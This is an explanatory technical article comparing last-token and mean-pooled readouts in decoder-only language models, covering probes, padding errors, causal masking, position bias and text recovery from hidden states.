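# Last-token and mean-pooled readouts in decoder-only language models

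## What does it mean to read a text out of a language model?

A decoder-only language model, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen, is a neural network that processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. Many applications instead need one vector or score for the whole text. For example, a search engine can compare a query's vector with those of documents, and a monitor can use a score to flag dangerous requests. A readout is the rule for turning the many vectors into that single vector or score.

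The two simplest readouts are the vector at the last token and the average of the vectors at all tokens. It is not obvious that either should work. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that developers train these models to predict the next token, and that this training does not reward the last vector for summarising a sentence. It does not reward a good average either.

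### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "The soup was cold." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, calls these numbers input IDs. Tokenizers differ in where they cut, but suppose this one produces five tokens, at positions 1 to 5: "The", "soup", "was", "cold" and the full stop.

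The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its token embedding, and passes all five vectors through a stack of layers. Typically, each vector contains several thousand numbers, and stacks range from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). Each layer has an attention step, which updates the vector at each position using information only from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately.

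Neither step replaces the vector; each adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For one position after L layers:

h = e + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here e is the token embedding, a_k is what the attention step of layer k adds, and m_k is what its feed-forward step adds. The total h is the hidden state. At position 4 it starts out as the embedding of "cold", which is the same in a sentence about soup and in one about the weather. Later layers can add information from earlier words, for instance that the cold thing is soup.

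*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that although the state is a sum of contributions, each contribution depends non-linearly on the earlier ones. Adding a vector at layer 10 therefore also changes what the later layers add.

Every layer produces a state at every position, so a readout must also specify the layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) read three models about 44% of the way through their layers (layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). FlagEmbedding, a software package for embedding models, uses the states after the final layer.

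### The two readouts

For a text of n tokens with hidden states h_1 to h_n at the chosen layer, the last-token readout is

h_last = h_n

and the mean-pooled readout is

h_mean = (1/n)(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

Real hidden states are too long to print, so this example uses a toy model whose states have only two numbers: (2, 0) for "The", (4, 1) for "soup", (1, 0) for "was", (1, 5) for "cold" and (2, 4) for the full stop. Then h_last is (2, 4). The five states add up to (10, 10), so h_mean is (2, 2). Both are the same size as a single hidden state, however long the text is.

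A mean-pooled readout can average over only some of the tokens, so the term "mean-pooled" is an incomplete description unless the positions are also given. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages over the 128 tokens a model generated and leaves out the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, include only 7 of the 56 tokens in one example conversation. They also exclude template tokens, the fixed tokens that a chat format puts around each message. In one dataset, these made up 53% of the tokens in a training row and diluted the average.

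### Comparing texts and detecting properties

An embedding model gives each text one vector, in such a way that similar texts get similar vectors. (This is a second sense of "embedding", for a whole text and not for a token.) The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v / (|u| |v|), where the dot product u · v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Qwen's published example for Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B compares two queries with two documents. The first query has a similarity of 0.7646 with the first document and 0.1414 with the second, while the second query has similarities of 0.1355 and 0.6000. A search program would therefore return the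 first document for the first query and the second document for the second query. Because the cosine ignores length, averaging the states gives the same similarity as adding them up. By default, FlagEmbedding scales every vector to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to detect some property of the text, such as whether a restaurant review is a complaint. Training the probe does not change the model. The simplest probe is a direction w, which gives a hidden state h the score w · h. A higher score counts as more evidence for the property.

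Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random text with the property scores above a random text without it. If two complaints score 10 and 7 and two other reviews score 8 and 3, the complaint scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. As Bajwa and Poesio note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy, it needs no threshold.

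The quickest way to get a direction is to subtract. Average the states of the texts that have the property, average the states of those that lack it, and take the difference of means. If complaints average (3, 5) and other reviews (2, 3), then w = (1, 2). Logistic regression gets its direction by fitting. It models the probability that a text has the property as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and adjusts w and the constant b until the labels of the training texts become as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The states with p = 0.5 form a flat boundary, and w is the direction at right angles to it.

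The two methods disagree because the difference of means doesn't account for how much texts of the same class vary. Suppose that within both classes the first number has variance 1 and the second has variance 16, and that they vary independently and normally. The direction (1, 2) then gives more weight to the noisier number and reaches an AUROC of about 0.67. Dividing each entry by its variance gives (1, 0.125), which reaches about 0.79, and no other direction does better. Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression has this same adjusted direction under these ideal conditions. Real training sets often have fewer texts than a state has numbers. If the classes are then fully separable and the penalty is weak, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them.

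### Averaging scores and averaging states

A probe can score any vector of the right size. One can therefore score every token and average the scores, or average the states and score the result. For a linear probe these come to the same thing:

(1/n)(w · h_1 + … + w · h_n) = w · [(1/n)(h_1 + … + h_n)] = w · h_mean

With w = (1, 2), the five tokens of the soup sentence score 2, 6, 1, 11 and 10. Their average is 6, and the score of the averaged state (2, 2) is also 6. The last-token readout gives 10. Adding a constant b to every score keeps the average score equal to the score of the averaged state, since the average of b is b.

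Descriptions in the literature can look inconsistent to readers who don't know this. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes its mean probe as a score based on the mean activation, but gives a formula that averages token scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use the same formula for what they call a mean pooled linear probe. One practical advantage of scoring the tokens first is that the separate scores can be shown as a heat map of the text, as Bajwa and Poesio do.

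The equality no longer holds when a non-linear step comes before the averaging, such as turning each token's score into a probability or applying a cut-off. For example, a probe that outputs only the amount by which a score exceeds 8 gives 0, 0, 0, 3 and 2 on the five tokens, which average to 1, but it gives 0 on the averaged state. Kramár and colleagues also define a probe that runs a small neural network on each token and averages the outputs, which is a different probe from the same network applied to h_mean.

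Max pooling is more confusing because the term has two meanings. Sadeghi and Becker test a version that keeps the highest token score, which is 11 in the toy sentence. Hazenoot and colleagues instead take the largest value of each vector entry across all positions. In the toy sentence, this gives the vector (4, 5), which scores 14, higher than any of the tokens.

The points above apply to scoring with a fixed direction. In training, a logistic regression fitted to single tokens, each given the label of its text, will generally produce a different direction from one fitted to averaged texts. The single tokens include words like "The" and "was", whose states may hold little about the complaint, while averaging smooths out much of that scatter. The difference of means can also change, because combining all the tokens of a class gives long texts more weight than short ones. The result is guaranteed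 to match the one from averaged texts only if all texts have the same length. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the training loss from the score of the whole text, which for a linear probe amounts to training on averages.

A direction estimated at the last token is different again, because the states there have their own class means and scatter. Sadeghi and Becker therefore estimated w separately from averaged states for the mean-pooled readout. When they applied the last-token direction to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six of their tests. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between training and scoring, though taking the maximum may account for part of it.

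### Which token is the last?

In the soup sentence, the last token is the full stop, and the last word is at position 4. Some tokenizers append a special end-of-sequence token, which would be at position 6. In a chat model, the template tokens that close the user's message and open the reply come even later. Each of these positions has its own hidden state, and "last token" can refer to any of them.

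Researchers read from different places in a text. Sadeghi and Becker use no chat template and cut reviews off after 120 words, so their last token can fall in the middle of a sentence. Bajwa and Poesio remove the last five words of a factual statement so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely; in one example, the last remaining token is "as". *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) surveys classifiers, some of which read the last token of each answer option and others the last token of the prompt.

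Hazenoot and colleagues place each sentence inside a fixed instruction and then inside a chat template, so the token they read is not part of the sentence. When they changed the end of the instruction from "Answer:" to "Reason step-by-step. Final answer:", accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points on two 8-billion-parameter models, and by 5.6 points for one method on a larger Gemma model. Most of the wording effects they measured were small enough to be chance, but the 5.6-point change is a reason to report the exact position of the token read.

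### Padding errors

A researcher who has chosen a token can still read the wrong one because of a software error. Programs process texts in batches, and every text in a batch must have the same number of positions, so shorter texts are filled out with padding tokens. An attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. If the soup sentence shares a batch with a text of eight tokens, it gets three padding tokens. Right padding puts them after the full stop, so the mask is 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0. Left padding puts them in front, so the mask is 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1. The final position holds the full stop only with left padding.

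FlagEmbedding's code handles both left and right padding. If the final position holds a real token in every text of the batch, the code takes the state there. Otherwise it counts the real tokens in each text and subtracts one, because it numbers positions from 0. For the right-padded soup sentence, that gives 5 − 1 = 4, the position of the full stop. With left padding, position 4 would hold "soup".

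The Transformers library contained this mistake in a classifier built on the model BioGPT. The classifier read an earlier token and returned wrong outputs without an error message, according to the note on the correction, *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. An earlier change to the library, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, had already revised the calculation in other classifiers.

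Recognising padding by its token number is risky because some models use the same token for padding and for the start or end marker. In Qwen3 the shared number is 151643, and *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* fixed a warning that misfired for this reason. If the end-of-sequence token is also the padding token, a program that identifies padding by number will skip a genuine end token and read the one before it. A mean-pooled readout must exclude padding from both the sum and the count n.

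Without an attention mask, the model treats padding as text, so a program can read the right position and still get the wrong vector. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) simulated this error in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before prompts in ten models. Hidden states shifted markedly in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models but stayed fairly stable in the Gemma models.

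## Why can only the final position see the whole input?

The causal mask in the attention step prevents information from passing from a later position to an earlier one. In the soup sentence, the hidden state at "soup" therefore cannot contain information from the later word "cold" in any layer, but the state at the full stop can.

### How the mask enters the attention step

At each position, the attention step multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For positions i and j it computes a score, where d is the number of entries in a query or key:

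s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii)) if j ≤ i

A_ij = 0 if j > i

The second line is the causal mask. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, writes it as a matrix that adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, and the exponential of minus infinity is 0. Finally, the step computes the weighted sum

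A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i

and adds a transformed version of it to the hidden state at position i. At "soup", in position 2, this is a mixture of two values, one from "The" and one from "soup" itself. At the full stop it is a mixture of five. Real models compute many such mixtures side by side in each layer, all with the same mask.

### Why more layers do not help

After any number of layers, the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. A single layer clearly keeps "cold" out of the state at "soup". With 80 layers, it is less obvious that information about "cold" can't reach "soup" through other positions, but induction over the layers proves it.

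Before the first layer, the state at position i is the embedding of token i, to which some models add a vector that encodes the number i. This state therefore doesn't depend on any later token.

Now suppose the claim holds after some layer. In the next layer, the attention step at position i uses only the states at positions 1 to i. The state at each such position j depends only on tokens 1 to j, and j is at most i, so nothing after token i can enter. The feed-forward step and the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, use only the state at position i. The claim therefore holds after the next layer, and so after every layer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) state the same dependence in *Transformers need glasses!* for a standard layer with all of these parts.

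A detour from "cold" to "soup" would need at least one step from a later position to an earlier one, and the mask removes that step in every layer. At the last position the mask removes nothing. One layer is enough to reach the whole input there, since softmax weights are never exactly zero. (Some models use sliding-window layers, in which a position attends only to the w most recent positions, itself included. The reach then grows by w − 1 positions per layer.)

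The first position can attend only to itself, with weight 1, so its state is the same for all texts that start with the same token. Many tokenizers put a special start token in front of every text, which makes the first state a constant that carries no information about the text. More generally, two texts with the same first k tokens have the same states at those k positions. Software therefore stores the keys and values of a shared opening and reuses them. As *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes, bidirectional attention rules out such reuse, because the states of the opening would change with whatever follows.

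### Counting influence in a toy model

The proof shows which tokens can affect a state, but not how much. A toy model with four tokens gives a first idea. In each layer, every position replaces its state with the plain average of the states it may attend to. The model has no residual connection (the addition of each step's output to the existing state) and no feed-forward step. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) also uses uniform weights to model an untrained network, because its random queries and keys give scores near zero.

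After one layer, the state at position 1 is token 1, the state at position 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and so on. In the last state, each of the four tokens has a weight of 0.25. In the mean of all four states, token 1 has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.521, while token 4 appears only in the last state and has a weight of (1/4)/4, or 0.063.

| Readout | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
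|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last state, one layer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mean, one layer | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Last state, two layers | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Mean, two layers | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |

The second and third rows are equal because the last position in the second layer averages the four first-layer states with equal weight, as the mean-pooled readout does. In this toy model, the last-token readout is therefore the same as the mean-pooled readout of the layer below. Both readouts give more weight to the start of the text, but the mean-pooled readout does so one layer earlier.

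This is why Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) warn in *MEXA*, a method for testing how well models handle many languages, that plain averaging favours the first words of a sentence. They weight position t in proportion to t instead. With four positions, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the one-layer toy model, the four tokens then count for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in order, so earlier tokens still count for more, but by less than with plain averaging.

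Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, prove a general version of the count for real decoder-only models. They combine the attention and residual flow of all layers into one mixing matrix, with a row for each final state and a column for each input token. The sensitivity of the last state to token i is at most a constant times the entry for token i in the last row. For the mean, the limit is the same constant times the average of column i. These are only upper limits, and the real sensitivities may be far lower, so the theorem alone does not establish the paper's conclusion that the mean is more robust to the loss of single tokens. The comparison also depends on the token. The final token appears only in the last row, so its limit under the mean is 1/n of its limit at the last position.

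### What residual connections change

Real models have residual connections, which the toy can imitate by making each layer's new state half the old state and half the average. After two layers, the last state weights the four tokens 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391. The final token now counts most, the first comes second, and the third counts least. Mean pooling instead gives weights of 0.503, 0.248, 0.151 and 0.098, which still decline from the first token to the last.

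In this version, the bias towards the end of the input eventually disappears as layers are added. Each layer multiplies the last token's weight in the last state by 0.625 (0.5 directly and 0.125 through the average), so less than 0.01 remains after ten layers.

In a trained model, attention weights also depend on content, so a position can attend strongly to one relevant word far back. Most models also encode distance in a way that tends to favour nearby positions. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens, while RoPE, the more common method, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

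### Theory and measurements of position bias

A small theoretical literature examines how these forces combine to produce position bias, the tendency of a model to use some positions more than others regardless of content. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in attention-only models, the influence on every position converges exponentially on the first token as layers are added. The intuition comes from a random walk that starts at the last position in the top layer and, at each layer on the way down, jumps from position i to position j with probability A_ij. The walk can stay where it is or move left, but never right, so it eventually gets stuck at position 1.

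Distance penalties slow this down. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues found that the most influential token after t layers lies about t/(e^m − 1) positions back, or about 49 positions for m = 0.5 and 32 layers. A larger penalty moves this position towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start. They also trained small attention-only networks on lists of eight items and found that more layers strengthened the preference for early items, with or without a distance encoding.

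Large pretrained models do not collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Two later papers attribute it to the missing residual connections. Chowdhury added them to the uniform toy model and derived a U-shaped influence curve, with a tail at the start and a spike at the final token. Chowdhury then tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, by measuring how strongly its last state responds to small changes at each of 2,048 positions. The untrained network matched the formula's rank order almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). The strongest response was about 100 times the weakest in the untrained network and about 1,000 times the weakest in the trained one. Training also spread the spike at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the text, so the trained model's last state responds strongly to a stretch of recent tokens.

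Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much attention contributes relative to the residual path in each layer, and used these shares to predict how much each position influences the last one. They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten pretrained models, from 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They defined the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text length. The error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 with the measured shares. The measured influence profiles were broad and often U-shaped. Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved, under some technical assumptions, that influence collapses onto the first token with unlimited depth only if the attention shares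 of all layers add up to infinity. This is consistent with the toy model, where a fixed share of one half per layer leads to collapse.

A preference for early text can also arise without a causal mask. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall the items of a list in any order. A recurrent network that works from left to right recalled the first items best, while T5, whose encoder uses bidirectional attention, showed no such advantage. That result points to left-to-right processing as the cause. But Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, found the preference in two embedding models without a causal mask. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in all or many of the possible orders, and compared the vector of the whole document with that of each article. The vector of whichever article came first was closest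 to that of the document, even in jina-v3, which uses a mean-pooled readout. The causal mask should therefore make a mean-pooled vector favor early text, but finding that preference does not prove that the mask caused it.

### Same opening, opposite endings

The hardest case for averaging is a pair of texts that differ only at the end. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". If each word is one token, the states at the first three of the seven positions are identical in both sentences, so they cannot reflect whether a complaint follows.

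A simple calculation shows the effect on similarity. Suppose the three shared states all equal u, the four remaining states of the first sentence equal v, and those of the second equal v′, where u, v and v′ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The last-token readouts then have a cosine of 0. The means are (3u + 4v)/7 and (3u + 4v′)/7, and their cosine is 9/25, or 0.36, which comes entirely from the shared opening.

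Springer and colleagues tested the problem on Mistral-7B with sentences that GPT-4 wrote. They used the model's vectors to judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The mean-pooled readout did well when the answer depended on the openings, but poorly when all three openings were similar and the answer depended on the endings. The last-token readout was accurate on the sentences with similar openings, but it failed once they appended a single random token to every sentence. *Causal2Vec* (2025), a method for turning decoder-only models into embedding models, addresses the same weakness by joining the end-of-sequence state with the state of an added token that summarises the text.

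### Access is not content

With the random token, the last position could still attend to every word of the sentence. The induction proof establishes which tokens a state can depend on, but not how much information the state holds about them. The last state is a vector of fixed size, and measurements show that it loses some of the input. The model also uses it to predict the next token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) found that states resemble the current token in the earlier layers and switch to resembling the predicted next token deep in the network. A last state from a late layer may therefore hold more information about the next word than about the sentence so far.

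Early states can contain predictions about later tokens, even though they have no access to those tokens. After "The soup was", a model may already predict a complaint, and a probe could detect that prediction. The probe would detect the same prediction whether the next word was "cold" or "delicious".

A mean-pooled readout also depends on every token, because the mean includes the last state with weight 1/n. The proof therefore doesn't show that mean pooling misses the end of a text. The last state's weight is a fifth in the soup sentence but only a thousandth in a text of 1,000 tokens. Whether a probe can still detect its contribution in the longer text depends on how much the other 999 states vary along the probe's direction.

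## How much of the input does the final position hold?

Different texts almost always have different last states, so the last state identifies the whole text. But some different texts have last states so close together that a computer may not be able to tell them apart. These two theoretical results are compatible because a state can be unique to a text without containing a usable summary of it.

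### Why different texts get different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1, a decoder-only model produces a different last state for every text up to its length limit. This holds if the weights start at random values from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

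Every component of the model must also be analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point. Softmax and the activation function GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero.

The proof takes two texts s and s′ and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights θ:

D(θ) = |h_s(θ) − h_s′(θ)|²

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability 0. One choice of weights with D(θ) > 0 rules out the first case. If the texts differ in the last token, such weights can switch off attention and the feed-forward steps, so the states differ because the embeddings do. If the texts differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so all the exceptional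 weights together still have measure zero. Gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the weights into that set.

D can be zero everywhere in simpler models. A one-layer model without position information produces the same last state for "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." regardless of its weights, because the full stop attends to the same collection of tokens in both.

The theorem already applies to random weights, before the model has learned anything, so it can't show that the last state is a good summary. Similarly, the hash codes of two different files almost certainly differ, but you can't tell from them what the files are about. Injectivity is also no reason to prefer the last state to the mean. The mean is an analytic function of the weights too, so the same argument should work for any two texts whose means differ under some choice of weights.

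### Collision tests

The theorem treats states as real numbers, but computers round them. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) points out that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits, enough to encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. There are more possible texts of 1,932 tokens than such vectors, so some of those texts must share a state. But nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish, so the count doesn't show whether real texts share a state.

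Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions between the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. In about 5 billion comparisons, no two states were closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model. That is ten times the number of token pairs in Gemma 3's vocabulary, which suggests that they compared only texts that share a prompt and differ in the last token. Such texts are the easiest to tell apart because the last token's embedding enters the last state directly.

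*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that rounding keeps distinct states distinct if it moves each one by less than half the smallest distance m between any two. Rounding d numbers to multiples of δ moves a state by at most √d · δ/2, so any δ below m/√d is safe. For Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 4,096 and the distance of 0.62 found above, any δ below about 0.0097 is safe. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the states to 8 bits and a few after rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the states.

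### Reconstructing the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact input from hidden states. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT receives the states at all positions, so this result is not evidence about how much of the input the last state holds by itself.

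The method of Nikolaou and colleagues starts with the state at position 1, which depends only on the first token, and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then does the same at each later position, where only one token is still unknown. For n tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most n · V trials, or about a million for GPT-2 and 20 tokens. With only the last state, trying every possible text would take up to V^n trials, or about 10^94. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the text from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the states at all positions.

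### Nearly identical states

Barbero and colleagues compare a text with the same text with its last token repeated once more. They prove that if the influence of position information fades with distance, the difference between the two last states goes to zero as the text gets longer. They call this representational collapse.

In a toy model that averages its inputs, rounding can erase the difference between two sequences. A 0 followed by 18 ones averages 18/19, or about 0.947, and a 0 followed by 19 ones averages 19/20, or 0.950. In exact arithmetic, adding another one always changes the average, however many ones there are. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can only store multiples of 1/256 just below 1, so both averages round to 243/256.

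Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the digits in a row of ones, and compared the final states for rows whose lengths differed by one digit. At around 50 digits, the difference between the states was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct. Long runs of one token are rare in ordinary text, which may be why Nikolaou and colleagues did not observe the problem in their sample.

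The same paper describes a second effect, oversquashing, in which the last state can lose sensitivity to single tokens when information from many positions has to pass through one vector. An early token can reach the last position by many routes through the layers, while the last token has only the direct route at its own position. Barbero and colleagues connect this to their tests of Gemini 1.5, which was better at copying the first digit of a long sequence than the last. Given a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to give the last digit as one when the sequence reached about 300 digits.

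### Unique but hard to read

The last states of two texts can be far enough apart to count as distinct in a collision test and still have a cosine similarity close to 1. Suppose two texts lead to the same next-token prediction, but only one is a complaint. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors that represent the prediction and the complaint. If the last states are 10p + 0.1c and 10p − 0.1c, they are 0.2 apart, which is 200,000 times the collision threshold of Nikolaou and colleagues. But their cosine similarity is 0.9998, so a search engine that relies on it would treat the texts as near duplicates.

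A probe can do better by ignoring p and scoring only along c. How well that works depends on how much the states vary along c for other reasons. If scores along c are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.1 for complaints and −0.1 for other texts, the AUROC is above 0.99 when the standard deviation within each class is 0.05, but about 0.56 when it is 1. A property can also be encoded non-linearly, so that no single direction separates the classes.

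Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. This is correct in the strict sense of their theorem but offers little help in choosing a readout. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that even the model's next-token probabilities almost surely identify the whole input, yet few people would use those probabilities as a summary of a long document.

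### Does averaging reduce oversquashing?

Ding and colleagues argue that averaging makes a readout more robust to oversquashing. Their theorem, which the previous section introduced, limits how much a readout can change when the embedding of token i changes slightly:

last state: sensitivity to token i ≤ K · A(n, i)

mean: sensitivity to token i ≤ (K/n) · [A(1, i) + … + A(n, i)]

Here A is the mixing matrix and K is the constant. Ding and colleagues reason that the single entry A(n, i) can shrink quickly with depth, whereas the column sum includes all of token i's influence.

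In the earlier toy model with two layers and residual connections, the mean has the higher limit for tokens 1 and 2, and the last state does for tokens 3 and 4. Each row of A adds up to 1, so the limits for all tokens add up to K under either readout. Averaging moves some of this total from late tokens to early ones but can't raise it.

The argument still fails at great depth. Ding and colleagues cite the extreme case in which every row of A converges on the first token, so that A(n, i) goes to zero for every later token. But all the other entries in those columns also go to zero, and so does their mean.

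The limits can also be extremely loose. K is a product over layers, and if all the constants in its formula equal 1, each layer multiplies it by 4, which gives about 2 × 10^19 for 32 layers. The proof also assumes that the attention weights stay fixed when a token changes, but a word such as "not" could matter by changing what later positions attend to.

### Longer texts and untrained retrieval

The experiments in the same paper give better support for averaging. Ding and colleagues built long inputs by joining sentence pairs that people had rated about equally similar, then checked how well the vectors reproduced those ratings. The last-token readout got sharply worse as the inputs grew, while the mean-pooled readout was much more stable. Oversquashing could explain this, but it could also happen if the last state mainly reflects the final sentence.

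They also tested both readouts on document search, using three models that had not been trained for the task. The measure is NDCG@10, which counts relevant documents among the first ten results and gives more weight to those ranked higher. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | ArguAna, mean | ArguAna, last | SciFact, mean | SciFact, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.66 | 10.66 | 42.10 | 0.35 |
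| Gemma2-9B | 42.70 | 11.89 | 49.13 | 17.55 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 34.11 | 8.80 | 27.16 | 0.01 |

The task in ArguAna is to find counterarguments to an argument, and in SciFact it is to find abstracts that support or refute a scientific claim. The mean scored higher than the last state on these and on all five other datasets, for all three models. But its scores were often low too. On SCIDOCS, where the task is to find cited papers, Mistral-7B scored 2.80 with the mean and 0.27 with the last state. NV-Embed-v2, a trained embedding model based on Mistral-7B, scored 80.92 on SciFact.

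A score of 0.35 is little better than a random ranking, which is surprising because the final position can attend to the whole text. The choice of position may be part of the reason. An example input in the paper ends with an end-of-sequence token, and if the last-token readout used that token's state, the model had no more text to predict at that point.

### A state shaped by the next token

Even at an ordinary word, the training objective gives the model little reason to summarise the text in the last state. After the final layer, the model compares the state h with a learned output vector u_v for every token v in its vocabulary. Leaving aside the last normalisation step, the probability of token v is

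p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / (sum of exp(u_w · h) over all tokens w)

To make the correct next token more probable, gradient descent pushes h in the direction

u_next − (sum of p(v) u_v over all tokens v)

This moves h towards the output vector of the correct token and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compares this to contrastive learning, in which training pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart. Here, the matching vectors are those of a text and its next token. Texts that share a likely next token can therefore end up close together even if they are about different things. For example, "back" is a likely next word after both "The soup was cold, so I sent it" and "The laptop was faulty, so I sent it".

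Badger (2026) argues in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that next-token training doesn't reward storing the input in one vector, because the model can access the entire input at every step and usually needs only a few earlier tokens.

### Is the vector too small?

If the last state were too small to hold the input, a different training objective would not help much. Badger tested this with small transformers that had the same vector size but were trained differently. Badger froze each one, then trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token web texts from the final-layer state at the last token.

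| Training of the frozen transformer | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.01% |
| Next-token prediction, then retrieval | 5.29% |
| Reconstruction of the input | 33.5% |

The decoder recovered almost no more of the input after next-token training than from random weights, but more than six times as much after training for reconstruction. The gap was larger for a masked mixer, a related architecture that Badger also tested, at 5.48% after next-token training and 76.96% after training for reconstruction. The decoder had limited compute, so the low scores do not prove that the information was absent. For example, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the random network's states almost surely identify the text, yet the decoder recovered under 5% of the tokens.

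*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* also shows that one vector can hold a long text. It optimised a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from it. But that vector was optimised for one text, not computed by a model as it read. According to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), such vectors do not preserve the model's abilities on other tasks, so even a vector that reproduces every word can be a poor substitute for the text.

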